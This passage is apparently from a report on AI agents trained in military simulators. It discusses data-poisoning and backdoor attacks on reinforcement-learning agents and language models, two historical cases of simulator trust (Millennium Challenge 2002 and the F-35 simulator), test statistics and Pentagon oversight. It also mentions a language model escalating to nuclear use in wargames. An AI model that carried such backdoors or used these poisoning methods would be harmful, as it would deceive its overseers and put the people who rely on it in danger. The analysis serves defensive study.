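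This attack is worrying for military use because its trigger is the opponent's behaviour, which a real enemy controls, rather than an artificial signal like the one in Daze's control tasks. A contractor that supplied the Red force for a Blue agent's training would have all the access the attack needs.

### Poisoned recordings, libraries and finished models

Some agents learn from recordings instead of opponents, as Search's agent did when it imitated an autopilot. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) describes an attack on an agent that learned to drive this way. The attacker adds a trigger to what the driver saw at some of the moments when the driver accelerated. The recorded actions don't change, so checking whether each one was sensible would not reveal the attack. Altering 5% of the moments of acceleration, or 2.31% of the whole dataset, gave the attacker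 almost complete control over when the agent accelerated, while the agent still scored close to an unpoisoned one in normal driving.

*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on the rollout buffer, a part of the training software that few developers inspect. The buffer stores an agent's recent experience until the learning algorithm uses it. The researchers replaced it with a version that looks for a white mark in the corner of the image and alters the stored experience and rewards. Every agent trained with the altered library acquires the backdoor, even one retrained from scratch to remove it. Across six Atari games, the attack's success rate ranged from 23% to 100%. The researchers call the attack completely robust against retraining-based defences, but this holds only while the developer keeps using the same library.

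Their other attack edits a trained network and needs no training data. The edit takes minutes on a graphics processor and turns one neuron in each layer into part of a switch that responds to the trigger. The attack succeeded at least 99% of the time in all six games, and the agents kept 85–100% of their normal performance. Two published defences failed against it. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, one defence restored an agent compromised by an older attack to 20.9, but an agent compromised by this one still scored −20.4. *TrojanTO* (2025) describes a similar attack on pretrained models that uses poisoned runs making up about 0.3% of the total.

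Little of this research uses military data. *AutoDetect* (2025) is an exception. Few datasets of military vehicles are available, so the researchers collected and labelled their own pictures. They found that a known poisoning attack on object detectors seemed feasible on this data, and they judged most published methods for detecting poisoned data inadequate for military use.

### How many documents it takes to poison a language model

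Language models learn first from enormous amounts of public text, a stage called pretraining, and then from smaller curated datasets that turn them into assistants. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the public text an attacker would have to write to poison a model. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and planted a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

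About 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models of every size tested, but 100 were not. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training text. Developers therefore can't assume that a bigger dataset protects against poisoning.

Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, though, and users would notice it at once. Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. But in that test the attacker could alter the curated data. The team didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives later stages of training. Further training on clean data weakened another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. Anthropic acknowledges that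 the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether poisoning could make a model take a harmful action. The researchers poisoned the pretraining text of models that operate a computer but left their later training unpoisoned. With poison in 0.1% of the text, the more effective of two kinds of trigger produced a harmful command for 13.1% of prompts in a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The rate rose to 51.9% at 1.7 billion parameters and 92.7% at 4 billion. The other kind of trigger reached only 10.5% in the largest model.

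A prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, so 92.7% is consistent with an average of about 8% per attempt. The poison made up 0.1% of the text, or roughly 500,000 documents, which is far more than 250. With 2,500 poisoned documents and the weaker trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command for 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. So a backdoor can survive honest training and lead to harmful actions, but the figure of 250 documents doesn't apply to such actions. Success did rise with model size, and commercial models are much larger than any in this experiment.

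An attacker also has to get the documents into the training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated the chance of doing this by posting comments on web pages. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of test comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those survived filtering, which gives an overall chance of 0.13%. Getting 250 documents in would take attempts on about 190,000 pages, which could be done with automated posting.

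In separate training runs, such comments shifted models' preferences between rival companies like Boeing and Airbus. After honest fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the shift and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. In the work of Hu and colleagues, by contrast, larger models kept more of the backdoor, so the effect of size evidently depends on what the attacker plants.

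### Poisoned players and referees

Poisoning that shifts a model's preferences would be harder to notice in a wargame than a backdoor that produces gibberish, which the organisers would see and respond to by restarting the game. Suppose a language model acting as referee slightly overrates one country's missiles. Each ruling would look plausible, and the bias would show only in the pattern across many games. Because the referee determines the result of each move, poisoning it changes the transition rule without anyone editing the code.

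The trigger could be a place or unit name that belongs in the scenario anyway. To check for poisoning, organisers could replay the same games with the names changed, or with a referee from another developer. Some differences in the results would arise without poisoning, because a model's training data contains different material about Taiwan than about an invented island. Using one model as both player and referee makes the problem worse, because any poisoning would affect both roles and their agreement would prove nothing. The scenarios and ordinary training are enough to explain the escalation in published wargames without poisoning.

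Commercial models are already in everyday military use. The Pentagon added versions of ChatGPT and Grok to its GenAI.mil platform in late August 2026, with approval to handle controlled unclassified information, according to *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (Cody, 2026). A backdoor in a widely shared model would reach many offices at once, including any that use it to prepare or judge wargames.

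### Poisoning compared with disguise

Military interest in this subject predates the current language models. In *Negative, suppression is VOID*, a Marine Corps University thesis, Strom (2021), a Marine major, argues that armed forces should learn to deceive autonomous weapons because gunfire can't frighten them into taking cover. Strom compared data poisoning with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a finished system misread them. The tests used simple classifiers and clusters of computer-generated points, so their "simulated data" did not come from a combat simulator. The thesis is now mainly of historical interest, but its comparison of the two methods is still useful.

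Suppose a system takes one reading from each vehicle and compares it with the average for 100 friendly vehicles, which is 0, and the average for 100 enemy vehicles, which is 10. It treats anything above the midpoint, 5, as an enemy. An enemy vehicle that reads 7 can pass as friendly if a disguise lowers its reading by a little over 2. To get the same result by poisoning the training data, the enemy has to raise the friendly average to just over 4, for instance by adding 67 readings of 10 labelled "friendly", or ten readings of 45. The second method needs fewer readings, but a reviewer would easily spot values that extreme. Poisoning hides every enemy vehicle that reads 7 or less, whereas each vehicle needs its own disguise.

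### Deception through intelligence

An enemy can also change what an agent learns without breaking into a computer. A simulator's figures for foreign missiles come from intelligence, and the enemy controls much of what intelligence services can observe. It can keep a radar's best mode switched off in peacetime, test a missile at less than its full range, or set out decoys. Analysts turn what they see into an estimate, a modeller enters it in the simulator, and the agent trains on it. Everyone in this chain may work honestly, and the code would pass verification.

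Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, argued that technologies of misdirection were defeating the long-held American hope of seeing everything on the battlefield. Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, warned that using AI to analyze large amounts of data makes corrupting that data a possible military strategy.

Consider an invented mission in which an agent can fly straight to a target or take a detour. If $p$ is the chance of being shot down on the direct route, the two routes are worth

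$$V_{\text{direct}}=100-200p,\qquad V_{\text{detour}}=30$$

The intelligence estimate of $p$ is 0.3, so the direct route is worth 40 points in the simulator and the agent learns to take it. The true probability is 0.6, so in the real world the direct route is worth −20 points, 50 less than the detour.

The enemy only has to keep the estimate below 0.35, the point at which the two routes are equally good, so its defences don't have to look weak. It can also bluff with decoys. If the true chance were 0.1 but decoys raised the estimate to 0.4, the agent would take the detour and give up a route worth 80.

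Domain randomisation may not help. If the simulator draws $p$ evenly from 0 to 0.6, the average is still 0.3, so the direct route still scores 40 on average and the agent still takes it unless it can observe something that reveals the danger. A developer could instead train the agent to prefer the route with the better worst case, which is the detour. The detour scores 10 points less per mission than the direct route if the estimate of 0.3 is right, and 50 more if the true figure is 0.6. It therefore scores higher on average if the chance that the enemy has deceived the analysts is more than one in six.

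Combat would reveal the error, but slowly and with heavy losses. Five missions on the direct route would lose three aircraft on average. A commander who believed the estimate of 0.3 could still attribute this to bad luck, because at that risk three or more losses in five missions happen about 16% of the time.

### What stands in an attacker's way

Getting access to the training data is usually the hardest part of poisoning it. Anthropic argues that attackers were limited mainly by the difficulty of getting any data into a training set, rather than by the number of documents they needed. Many military datasets and simulators are also on closed networks. When attackers do have access, poisoning can be very cheap. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an attack that could poison 0.01% of an image dataset with 400 million entries for about $60. Attackers can also reach some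 of the data used after pretraining. *AI Integrity* (2026) points out that users could gradually shift a commercial model by drawing out bad answers and rating them highly.

An attacker also rarely knows which opponent, library or dataset will go into the final version. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the developer uses the poisoned training partner, a 50% chance that the backdoor survives later training, and a 50% chance that the trigger works in a real aircraft. The attack would then succeed 5% of the time. That might justify an inexpensive attempt, but a sensible commander would not build a war plan around it. Testing the trigger in peacetime would reduce the uncertainty but might reveal the backdoor.

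Later retraining works better against some attacks than others. It weakened the training-partner attack only slightly. Replacing the agent with one trained from scratch against uncompromised opponents would remove that attack, but a poisoned library would compromise the replacement too.

Deceiving intelligence services avoids the problem of access, but agencies compare several sources, so the enemy has to fool most of them. It also has to hide a weapon's real performance while still letting its own crews practise with it.

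### The public record

There is no publicly documented attack on a military simulator, either through its code or through the data and opponents it takes in. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because a victim might not notice an attack and would probably keep it secret. Attacks on ordinary software have been documented. Vyas and colleagues cite a malicious package that posed as part of PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and the 2024 compromise catalogued as CVE-2024-3094. These cases show that attackers tamper with shared components, including ones that AI developers use.

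Lists of real poisoning attacks need checking because they may include other kinds of attack. A 2022 article from the U.S. Naval Institute says poisoning attacks are real and cites a turtle that Google's software mistook for a rifle and a Tesla that was misled into oncoming traffic. In both cases, someone fooled an already trained system without poisoning its training data.

There is better evidence of interest in data poisoning than of its use. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) argues that the United States should secretly poison its adversaries' military AI, but it doesn't report any operation. In Israel, the security research institute INSS (2026) studied the threat with support from the national cyber directorate and the defence ministry's research arm, and called data poisoning "a major strategic vulnerability".

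### Tracing where data came from

The usual defence against these attacks is to check provenance, meaning where each dataset, model and component came from and who has changed it since. Hu and colleagues and Vyas and colleagues both recommend this. In May 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partners issued guidance on securing AI data (CISA, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, 2025). Its intended readers include defence companies and the owners of national security systems. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), the guidance covers provenance checks, digital signatures and source authentication for all third-party datasets.

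A digital signature shows that a file hasn't changed since someone signed it. It would expose the edited network of Vyas and colleagues if the original developer had signed the genuine one and the user checked the signature. It wouldn't protect against a training partner from a dishonest supplier, who would sign the hostile version. A developer also can't get billions of web pages signed by the people who wrote them. *AI Integrity* also cites research that found data-level defences insufficient, so developers still need to test the finished agent.

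Signatures can't detect deception through intelligence either, because the estimate of 0.3 came from the analysts and nobody altered it on the way. But if a provenance record gives the source and date of each weapon value in a simulator, and the analysts' confidence in it, a developer who learns that the enemy had been hiding a radar mode can find every agent trained on the old value and retrain it. Without such a record, analysts could correct the estimate to 0.6 while agents already in service kept flying the direct route.

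## Case reports and official reviews of simulators

In two well-documented cases, officials had to decide how far to trust a military simulator. In 2002, American commanders overruled a simulated defeat. Two decades later, the Pentagon delayed a formal decision on the F-35 fighter for years while engineers built a simulator good enough to finish testing the aircraft.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

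US Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge, a $250 million trial of new ways of fighting, in July and August 2002 on orders from Congress. The exercise was set in 2007 and had 13,500 participants, with live troops at nine sites and simulated forces at 17. In *Millennium Challenge*, Zenko (2015) describes a Blue team of 350 that represented the United States and a Red team of 90 that represented a Gulf power much like Iran or Iraq. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red.

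Van Riper had reason to be wary because, in an exercise the year before, the controllers had told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue never knew where they were. The controllers had assumed that future sensors would have found the missiles. Joint Forces Command then told Congress that the exercise had supported its ideas. This time its commander, General Buck Kernan, promised "free play" and said that Red could win.

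Blue sent Red an ultimatum that ended with a demand for surrender, and Van Riper decided to strike first. Red had kept its ships and aircraft moving for days so that their activity would look routine. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, code words in the morning call to prayer started the attack. Red fired missiles from land, merchant ships and low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats packed with explosives rammed the fleet. By Zenko's count, the attack sank 19 American ships, including the aircraft carrier, in five or ten minutes.

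According to Van Riper's (2002) report *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, which stayed secret until 2024, a retired naval officer with 30 years' experience assessed the damage. The report's table separates destroyed ships from those out of action, so the 19 ships may include some that stayed afloat. The controllers then ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper wrote that they had worked backwards from the smallest fleet Blue needed to continue.

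The controllers also restricted what Red could do next. They had already barred Red from starting significant attacks between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m., and they changed the night rules twice more in the first week. One version let Blue, but not Red, start a land battle at night. From 29 July, the exercise director sent orders to Red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper, who soon gave up command. Red had to switch on its air-defence radars so that Blue could destroy them, and the controllers planned to turn off any that survived. They refused to let Red use chemical weapons or, according to Zenko, fire on Blue's transport aircraft. When Blue couldn't gather enough troops to attack four islands, the controllers made Red's forces on two of them surrender.

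Kernan defended these decisions at a press briefing that September, published as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He argued that Van Riper had treated an experiment as if it were an exercise. The live troops had C-17 transport aircraft for only 36 hours. A real commander whose landing zone was contaminated with chemicals would wait or land elsewhere, but these troops could do neither. Kernan's argument is a good reason for refloating the fleet, because thousands of soldiers and marines were waiting to practise a landing that required the ships.

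Kernan also gave reasons to doubt the defeat itself. The live ships had to stay in approved training lanes near the coast, and the software moved their simulated counterparts to match. This put the fleet within sight of the enemy's shore, although the Navy would normally have fought from beyond the horizon. The model of the ships' self-defence weapons was designed for the open sea and fired on airliners and merchant ships, so the staff switched part of it off.

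Van Riper's report also describes a fault that the staff found only afterwards. They had linked the models in a way that prevented some of Blue's missiles from shooting down air-launched missiles. The naval officer removed every hit by an air-launched missile and found that Blue would have lost only one fewer ship. Neither general mentions a similar recount to correct for the fleet's position or its missing self-defence.

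The simulator also erred in Blue's favour. Blue's ships fired 117 interceptors. Even if the first 50 had arrived a year early, the other 67 would not have existed. Van Riper warned against drawing any conclusion from Blue's success at missile defence.

| Event | Source | Side it helped |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet placed close to shore | Simulator copied the live ships' positions | Red |
| Self-defence partly off | Staff's remedy for a faulty model | Red |
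| Air-launched missiles unstoppable | Fault in linking the models | Red |
| 67 interceptors too many | Unrealistic stocks | Blue |
| All but four ships restored | Controllers' ruling | Blue |
| Radars exposed to attack | Controllers' order | Blue |
| Two islands surrendered | Controllers' script | Blue |

The simulation therefore showed that a coordinated surprise attack could overwhelm a fleet that was close to shore and had part of its defences switched off. It is unknown how a properly placed fleet would have fared. The evidence about Blue's decisions is stronger because it doesn't depend on the missile models. Blue had warned in its own intelligence summary that Red was practising simultaneous strikes on an important American ship, but Blue did not react when Red rehearsed with about two-thirds of the aircraft it later planned to use.

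Kernan said that an advantage of simulation is that the staff can stop, change a setting and try again. Without using any live troops, the staff could have replayed the attack with the fleet over the horizon and its defences on. That would have settled much of the argument, but neither general mentions such a rerun.

The organisers' case is weakest in its interpretation of the later results. Zenko reports that officials told journalists the exercise had validated all 11 major concepts, although Kernan said that only two of the four main ideas were ready to go forward. Joint Forces Command conceded in its 752-page final report that the controllers had constrained Red until "the end state was scripted". According to Jones, in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, the same report described the loss of the carrier group as only "moderately unsuccessful".

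Developers who train an AI on old wargames would need to know about these rulings. In the official outcome, a fleet enters confined waters, suffers a surprise attack, loses four minor ships and goes on to win. An agent that learned from this outcome would underrate the danger of such an attack, even if the file recorded the controllers' decisions accurately.

Some rulings also do not appear in the recorded losses. Red wanted terrorists to shoot down an American transport aircraft, but the controllers refused because the computer running Blue's deployment schedule had too little spare memory to change it. The records therefore contain no attack on a transport, and a developer could easily conclude that the route was safe.

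### The F-35 simulator

US law forbids full-rate production of a major weapon until operational testing is complete. For the F-35, some of that testing could not be done in flight. American ranges have emulators that imitate the radar signals of enemy air defences, but the ranges don't have the newest foreign missiles and aircraft, such as Chinese fighters, or enough threats to recreate a dense defence.

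The Pentagon therefore planned 64 trials in the Joint Simulation Environment at a naval air station in Maryland. Pilots in mock cockpits fight simulated enemies there, and a program called F-35-in-a-Box reproduces the jet. Eleven trials covered defence against aircraft, 22 covered defence against cruise missiles, and 31 covered attacks on a combination of aircraft, ground targets and air defences. With the 89 open-air missions, the total was 153, of which 42% were in the simulator.

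Aviation Week's *U.S. Military Training Nears Leap In Simulation Capability* gives 2017 as the original date for the simulator. The F-35 programme took over the work from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, and found that combining the aircraft, weapons and threats was "a very daunting problem", as Defense Daily reported. The pandemic slowed the work further. Testers finished the last open-air trial in June 2021 and then waited more than two years for the simulator.

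Much of the remaining work was validation. In October 2022 the accrediting officials expected to approve 74% of the packages of evidence on individual components, according to that year's edition of DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*. The team still had to check that the models worked correctly together. This takes a separate check because the links between models can contain errors. In Millennium Challenge, one such error made some of Blue's missiles useless against air-launched missiles.

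Officials accredited the simulator "with limitations" on 1 September 2023, and the pilots completed all 64 trials by 21 September. The next edition of DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* lists 65 remaining deficiencies, including some in the models of the F-35, the surroundings and the threats. DOT&E reviewed the measures taken to compensate for them and judged that the trials would be adequate. Schmidt (2024) told Congress in April 2024 that the testing as a whole had been adequate.

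The Pentagon approved full-rate production of the F-35 in March 2024, more than three years later than officials had once expected. But Lockheed Martin kept building the aircraft during the delay. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the company had already built more than 900, so a bad simulator result would have come too late to change their design before they were built.

The public also can't tell how well the jet did. *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions*, by the watchdog group POGO, describes a redacted copy of the test report that the group obtained. Censors had blacked out the overall conclusions but left in some of the faults, such as a gun that could not hit its targets. "Adequate" in Schmidt's testimony means that the tests could determine how well the jet performs, but that finding is classified.

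Even with more time, flight tests could not fully validate the F-35 simulator. DOT&E warned in its report for 2019 that the simulator could mislead commanders and Congress if its models weren't checked against data from open-air flights. Flights can check how the simulated F-35 turns or how far away its radar detects targets, but they can't check the model of a foreign missile that the ranges don't have. The simulator was built to cover such threats, and its models of them depend on intelligence that may be wrong. The Have Remy flights had the same limit.

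Even the simulator's model of the F-35 may come to differ from the real aircraft. According to POGO's copy of the report, every F-35A flight in the tests used a jet whose stealth no longer met the standard. DOT&E's latest review, *F-35 Lightning II*, notes that none of the services has measured any version's radar signature in flight since the initial tests. If the simulated jet has a perfect stealth coating and the jets in service don't, the simulator will overestimate the real jets' chances of survival.

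New software also requires new validation. Engineers began adding the next version of the aircraft model in August 2024, and the programme expected to accredit it in early fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. The programme had a contract for only one model update beyond the release after that, and DOT&E called this limit unacceptable.

Officials accredited the simulator for 64 trials with human pilots, and the testers knew about the 65 deficiencies and could account for them. Before anyone trained an AI agent in it, officials would have to review each deficiency again to determine whether an agent could exploit it.

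### What a passed test tells

Shield AI's claimed win rate of 99.9% would take about 3,000 fights without a defeat to confirm because, if an agent's true failure rate in the simulator is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^{3000}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

$$(1-p)^{3000}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx 0.1\%$$

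This limit holds with 95% confidence only for missions like those in the test, run in the same simulator. Trials with human pilots are too slow to produce records this long. Even if the F-35 had succeeded in all 11 of its trials defending against aircraft, the same calculation would allow a failure rate of up to 24%.

The calculation says nothing about faults that the simulator can't show. Imagine 1,000 agents, of which 100 have a serious fault. The simulator can reveal the fault in 60 of them, but in the other 40 it depends on something the simulator leaves out. After thorough testing, those 40 pass along with the 900 sound agents. In general, if $f$ is the share of agents with a fault and $d$ is the share of faults that testing finds,

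$$\Pr(\text{fault}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{f(1-d)}{f(1-d)+(1-f)}=\frac{0.04}{0.94}\approx 4.3\%$$

The test was worth doing, because it cut the risk from 10% to 4.3%. But more of the same testing soon stops helping. In the table, a fault the simulator can show is assumed to cause a failure in one run out of 1,000.

| Runs without a failure | Chance that the agent has a fault |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
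| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 6.5% |
| 3,000 | 4.6% |
| 10,000 | 4.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.3% |

A second simulator can reduce the risk further. If it independently reveals 60% of the faults that the first misses, only 16 faulty agents pass both tests, and the risk falls to 1.7%. But if both simulators use the same wrong estimate of an enemy missile, they will miss the same faults, and the risk will stay near 4.3%.

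When a backdoor's trigger never appears in the tests, $d$ is zero. If 100 of the 1,000 agents have such a backdoor, all 1,000 pass, and the chance that a given agent has one is still 10%.

The 10% and 60% figures are invented, and nobody has published real values for a military simulator. Testers could roughly estimate $d$ by planting known faults in some agents and counting how many the tests catch. The estimate would probably be too high, because people can only plant faults they have thought of.

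### What reviewers have found

For half a century, reviewers have complained about the lack of evidence behind combat models. In 1975 the RAND analyst John Stockfisch called for a major shift of talent from building models to collecting data, including data from operational tests, according to The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017). A few years later GAO, the agency that audits the US government for Congress, described the scientific understanding of war as "relatively primitive". It said that any model must be accompanied by expert judgement, data and a theory of combat.

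The best-known criticism is *The Base of Sand Problem*, a 1991 white paper that Davis and Blumenthal wrote for the Pentagon. They argued that the armed forces were building ever more elaborate models on weak foundations and paying too little attention to whether the contents were right. Faster computers and better graphics don't help with this, and they may make a weak model more persuasive.

In their later appendix for the National Academies, Davis and colleagues reported a consensus that the Pentagon's models of whole theatres were "severely flawed". The models merged too much, ignored chance and hardly represented command, intelligence or information warfare. Many of the figures for the effect of terrain were old estimates, made when computers were too slow to check them against detailed simulations. The simulated forces followed scripts and could not adapt, so analysts had to adjust the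 scripts by hand. Some models of the 1980s had better decision-making, but it had disappeared from the models in use by the time of the appendix.

Learning agents would be an obvious replacement for the scripts because they adapt without an analyst's help, but they would also adapt to the old terrain figures.

Davis and colleagues also thought that many critics exaggerated, because skilled analysts had used even old-fashioned models realistically, including at the US command that prepared for the 1991 Gulf War. Davis and colleagues recommended linking detailed and broad models so that analysts could use each to correct the other. In *Modeling for Campaign Analysis*, Hillestad, Bennett and Moore (1996) advised the Pentagon to keep a range of models instead of building one "supermodel", and to open models and methods to critical peer review.

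The F-35 simulator meets some of these demands. Its builders had to compare it with flight data, independent officials examined the evidence, and DOT&E published the number of known deficiencies. Its long delay suggests why few other simulators are checked this way. Secrecy still prevents the broad outside review that Hillestad and colleagues wanted, at least for the threat models, where it would be most useful.

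### Rules and staff in 2025 and 2026

As written, the 2024 American instruction and manuals are sound. They cover simulators and AI-enabled systems separately, so anyone who wants to approve a combat agent on simulated evidence has to defend both the simulator and the agent. But the rules depend on people with the time and authority to apply them, and the Pentagon has since reduced both.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. DOT&E decides whether simulated trials are adequate, as it did for the F-35, so with fewer staff it will have to examine fewer simulators or examine each one less closely.

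The AI strategy of January 2026 then created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing requirements unless they are set by law. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, add that the strategy requires the department to adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of release. For comparison, the F-35 programme allowed more than two years to add one update of the aircraft to its simulator and accredit it. A language model is a different product, but 30 days is very little time to test how it behaves as a player or referee in a wargame.

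The simulator rules are department policy, so the board could presumably waive them, though Kane and Chaudhry don't report that it has. The board can't waive the law on operational testing. But that law applies when a major weapon is about to enter full-rate production, and an agent delivered as a software update may never reach that stage.

Kane and Chaudhry support much of the acceleration and think many of the old barriers should already have been removed. But they object that the Pentagon has not built up its capacity to evaluate what it adopts. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 made assurance (evidence that AI is reliable and controllable) one of its four pillars, but it named no office to provide that evidence and directed no money to it. They also argue that haste is self-defeating, because troops will avoid a system whose failures nobody has studied.

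The department also missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of the strategy's lead projects, which include the simulation project Ender's Foundry. Kane and Chaudhry found no official statement on the projects' progress.

Oversight of military AI is also understaffed. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports GAO's finding that the Pentagon office in charge of responsible AI use had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. By late November, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office had become the Super Intelligence Office on President Trump's orders. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts urged the new office to publish the kind of information its predecessor had supplied.

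The shortage also affects protection against tampering. The F-35's operational testers planned nine cybersecurity tests for fiscal 2025 but carried out three, mainly because the team had lost so many people. DOT&E recommends deeper tests of the aircraft, its logistics software, its training systems and "eventually" the Joint Simulation Environment.

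## What analysts conclude about strategy and human control

Analysts rely mostly on argument and expert judgement to assess how a faulty simulator would affect strategy or the people meant to control the AI, because nobody can yet compare wars fought with and without simulator-trained AI. Some of their premises rest on experiments, but none of those experiments involved a head of government or a real war.

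| Argument | Premise with experimental support | Premise that is judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Forces that share a simulator share its blind spots | Agents learn to rely on a simulator's errors | The errors would matter in the same battles |
| An enemy can choose whatever the simulator omits | An agent did worse against a missile with unfamiliar guidance | The enemy would discover the omission in time |
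| Simulated success breeds false confidence | Agents can score well by exploiting errors | Leaders would believe the scores |
| Doubt about predictions restrains leaders | None | Doubtful leaders would choose to wait |

### Shared blind spots

If a widely used simulator such as AFSIM makes a certain radar too easy to jam, every agent trained in it may learn to rely on jamming that radar, and they could all fail at once against the real one. Agents trained in different simulators would be less likely to fail together.

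A force might even accept worse simulators to get this variety. Suppose it has five units and needs at least three of them to work. If all five trained in one good simulator that has a 10% chance of a disabling error, the force succeeds 90% of the time. If each unit trained in its own cheaper simulator with a 20% chance of such an error, and the errors are independent, the force succeeds slightly more often:

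$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.8^{k}\,0.2^{5-k}\approx 94\%$$

The advantage of the cheaper, separate simulators disappears once each has a 25% chance of error. It also depends on how many units the commander can do without. A force that needed all five would succeed only 33% of the time with separate simulators. The errors won't be independent if every team copies the same intelligence estimate of the radar. A shared simulator also has more users looking for its mistakes, and each correction benefits all of them.

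Human planners rely on simplified models too. Generations of officers learned the 3:1 rule, and officers from the same staff college may make the same mistakes, so it is unfair to compare AI with a staff of fully independent thinkers. But an officer who has learned a bad rule has usually also seen tanks stuck in mud, and may object to an order that ignores mud. Copies of one agent have no experience outside the simulator, and they tend to make the same choice when given the same information.

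### An enemy who chooses the gap

A simulator's omissions would matter less if battles came up at random. Suppose an agent wins 90% of ordinary battles but only 20% of those involving a tactic its simulator leaves out. If the tactic appears in one battle in 50, the agent still wins 88.6% overall, but against an enemy who uses it every time, the agent wins only 20%.

The enemy has to learn of the gap first, perhaps by spying or by probing the agents in small clashes. The omitted tactic also has to be worth using, and modellers often leave a tactic out because it is a poor one. Say the enemy's best ordinary tactic wins 30% of battles, while the omitted one wins 25% against a prepared opponent and 60% against an unprepared one. If $q$ is the chance that the gap exists, the omitted tactic is the better choice when

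$$25+35q>30\quad\Rightarrow\quad q>\tfrac{1}{7}$$

An enemy that only suspected a simulator left out a certain tactic could still gain an advantage by using it. The advantage probably wouldn't last, because the other side could add the tactic to its simulator and retrain its agents, so a sensible enemy would save it for an important battle. Keeping the simulator secret makes its gaps harder to find, but it also excludes reviewers who might have helped fix them.

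Wargames without computers have gaps as well. *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar, 2025) cites a lecture at the US Naval War College in which Fleet Admiral Chester Nimitz said that players there had fought the war with Japan in so many ways that nothing in it came as a surprise except the kamikaze attacks. Nimitz was speaking as a victor to the college that had run the games, so he may have overstated their success. But if he was roughly right, his account supports the best argument for simulation, which is that a force can encounter most of a war's surprises before it fights.

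A learning agent could extend this search because it will try things that officers consider absurd, as Eurisko did with its fleets. But it could discover suicide attacks only in a simulator where an aircraft can damage a ship by crashing into it. Designers who had never imagined such an attack might well have left collisions out.

### False confidence and useful doubt

Compton and his co-authors, who work on wargames at the Naval War College, worry most about how simulated results affect the people who read them. Players can question and argue with a human referee who rules that a carrier has survived a missile attack, but they often accept the same result from a model that presents it with charts and probabilities, a tendency called automation bias. That result may depend on assumptions hidden in the code about how thousands of enemy ships and aircraft would behave. If a forecast rests on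 20 independent assumptions, each 95% likely to be right, the chance that all are right is only 36%, although not every wrong assumption would change the predicted winner.

Compton and colleagues expect this illusion of precision to produce overconfidence and eventually bad plans, but they describe no experiment that measured the effect in a wargame. The claim is plausible, though some officers distrust machines instead. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that in an older DARPA test of AI assistants in fighter cockpits, at least one pilot switched the assistant off, convinced it was dangerous.

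Overconfidence is most dangerous when a leader is deciding whether to start a war. Let a quick victory be worth 1 to the leader, a long war −4 and peace 0. If $p$ is the chance of a quick victory, attacking is worth

$$p-4(1-p)=5p-4$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 80%. A simulator that predicts a 90% chance therefore favours war. But suppose the leader sees a 30% risk that the simulator is unsound, and thinks the chance of a quick victory would then be only 50%. The overall chance drops to 78%, and the leader stays at peace. A modest amount of doubt has prevented the attack.

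This supports the idea that armed forces should tell leaders how little their simulators can predict. However, doubt is more likely to restrain a leader who is considering a war of choice than one who expects to be attacked. It restrains the leader in this example only because peace is safe. A leader who fears an enemy first strike may value waiting at −0.5, and attacking at 78% is worth −0.1, so an equally doubtful leader would attack. If the leader also doubted that their own forces could survive a strike, waiting would look even worse. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons far more readily in wargames with a deadline, which fits this pattern, but a language model may not behave as a president would.

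A pessimistic simulation can restrain leaders as well, provided they don't set it aside, as the organisers of Millennium Challenge did.

### The dispute over technology in wargames

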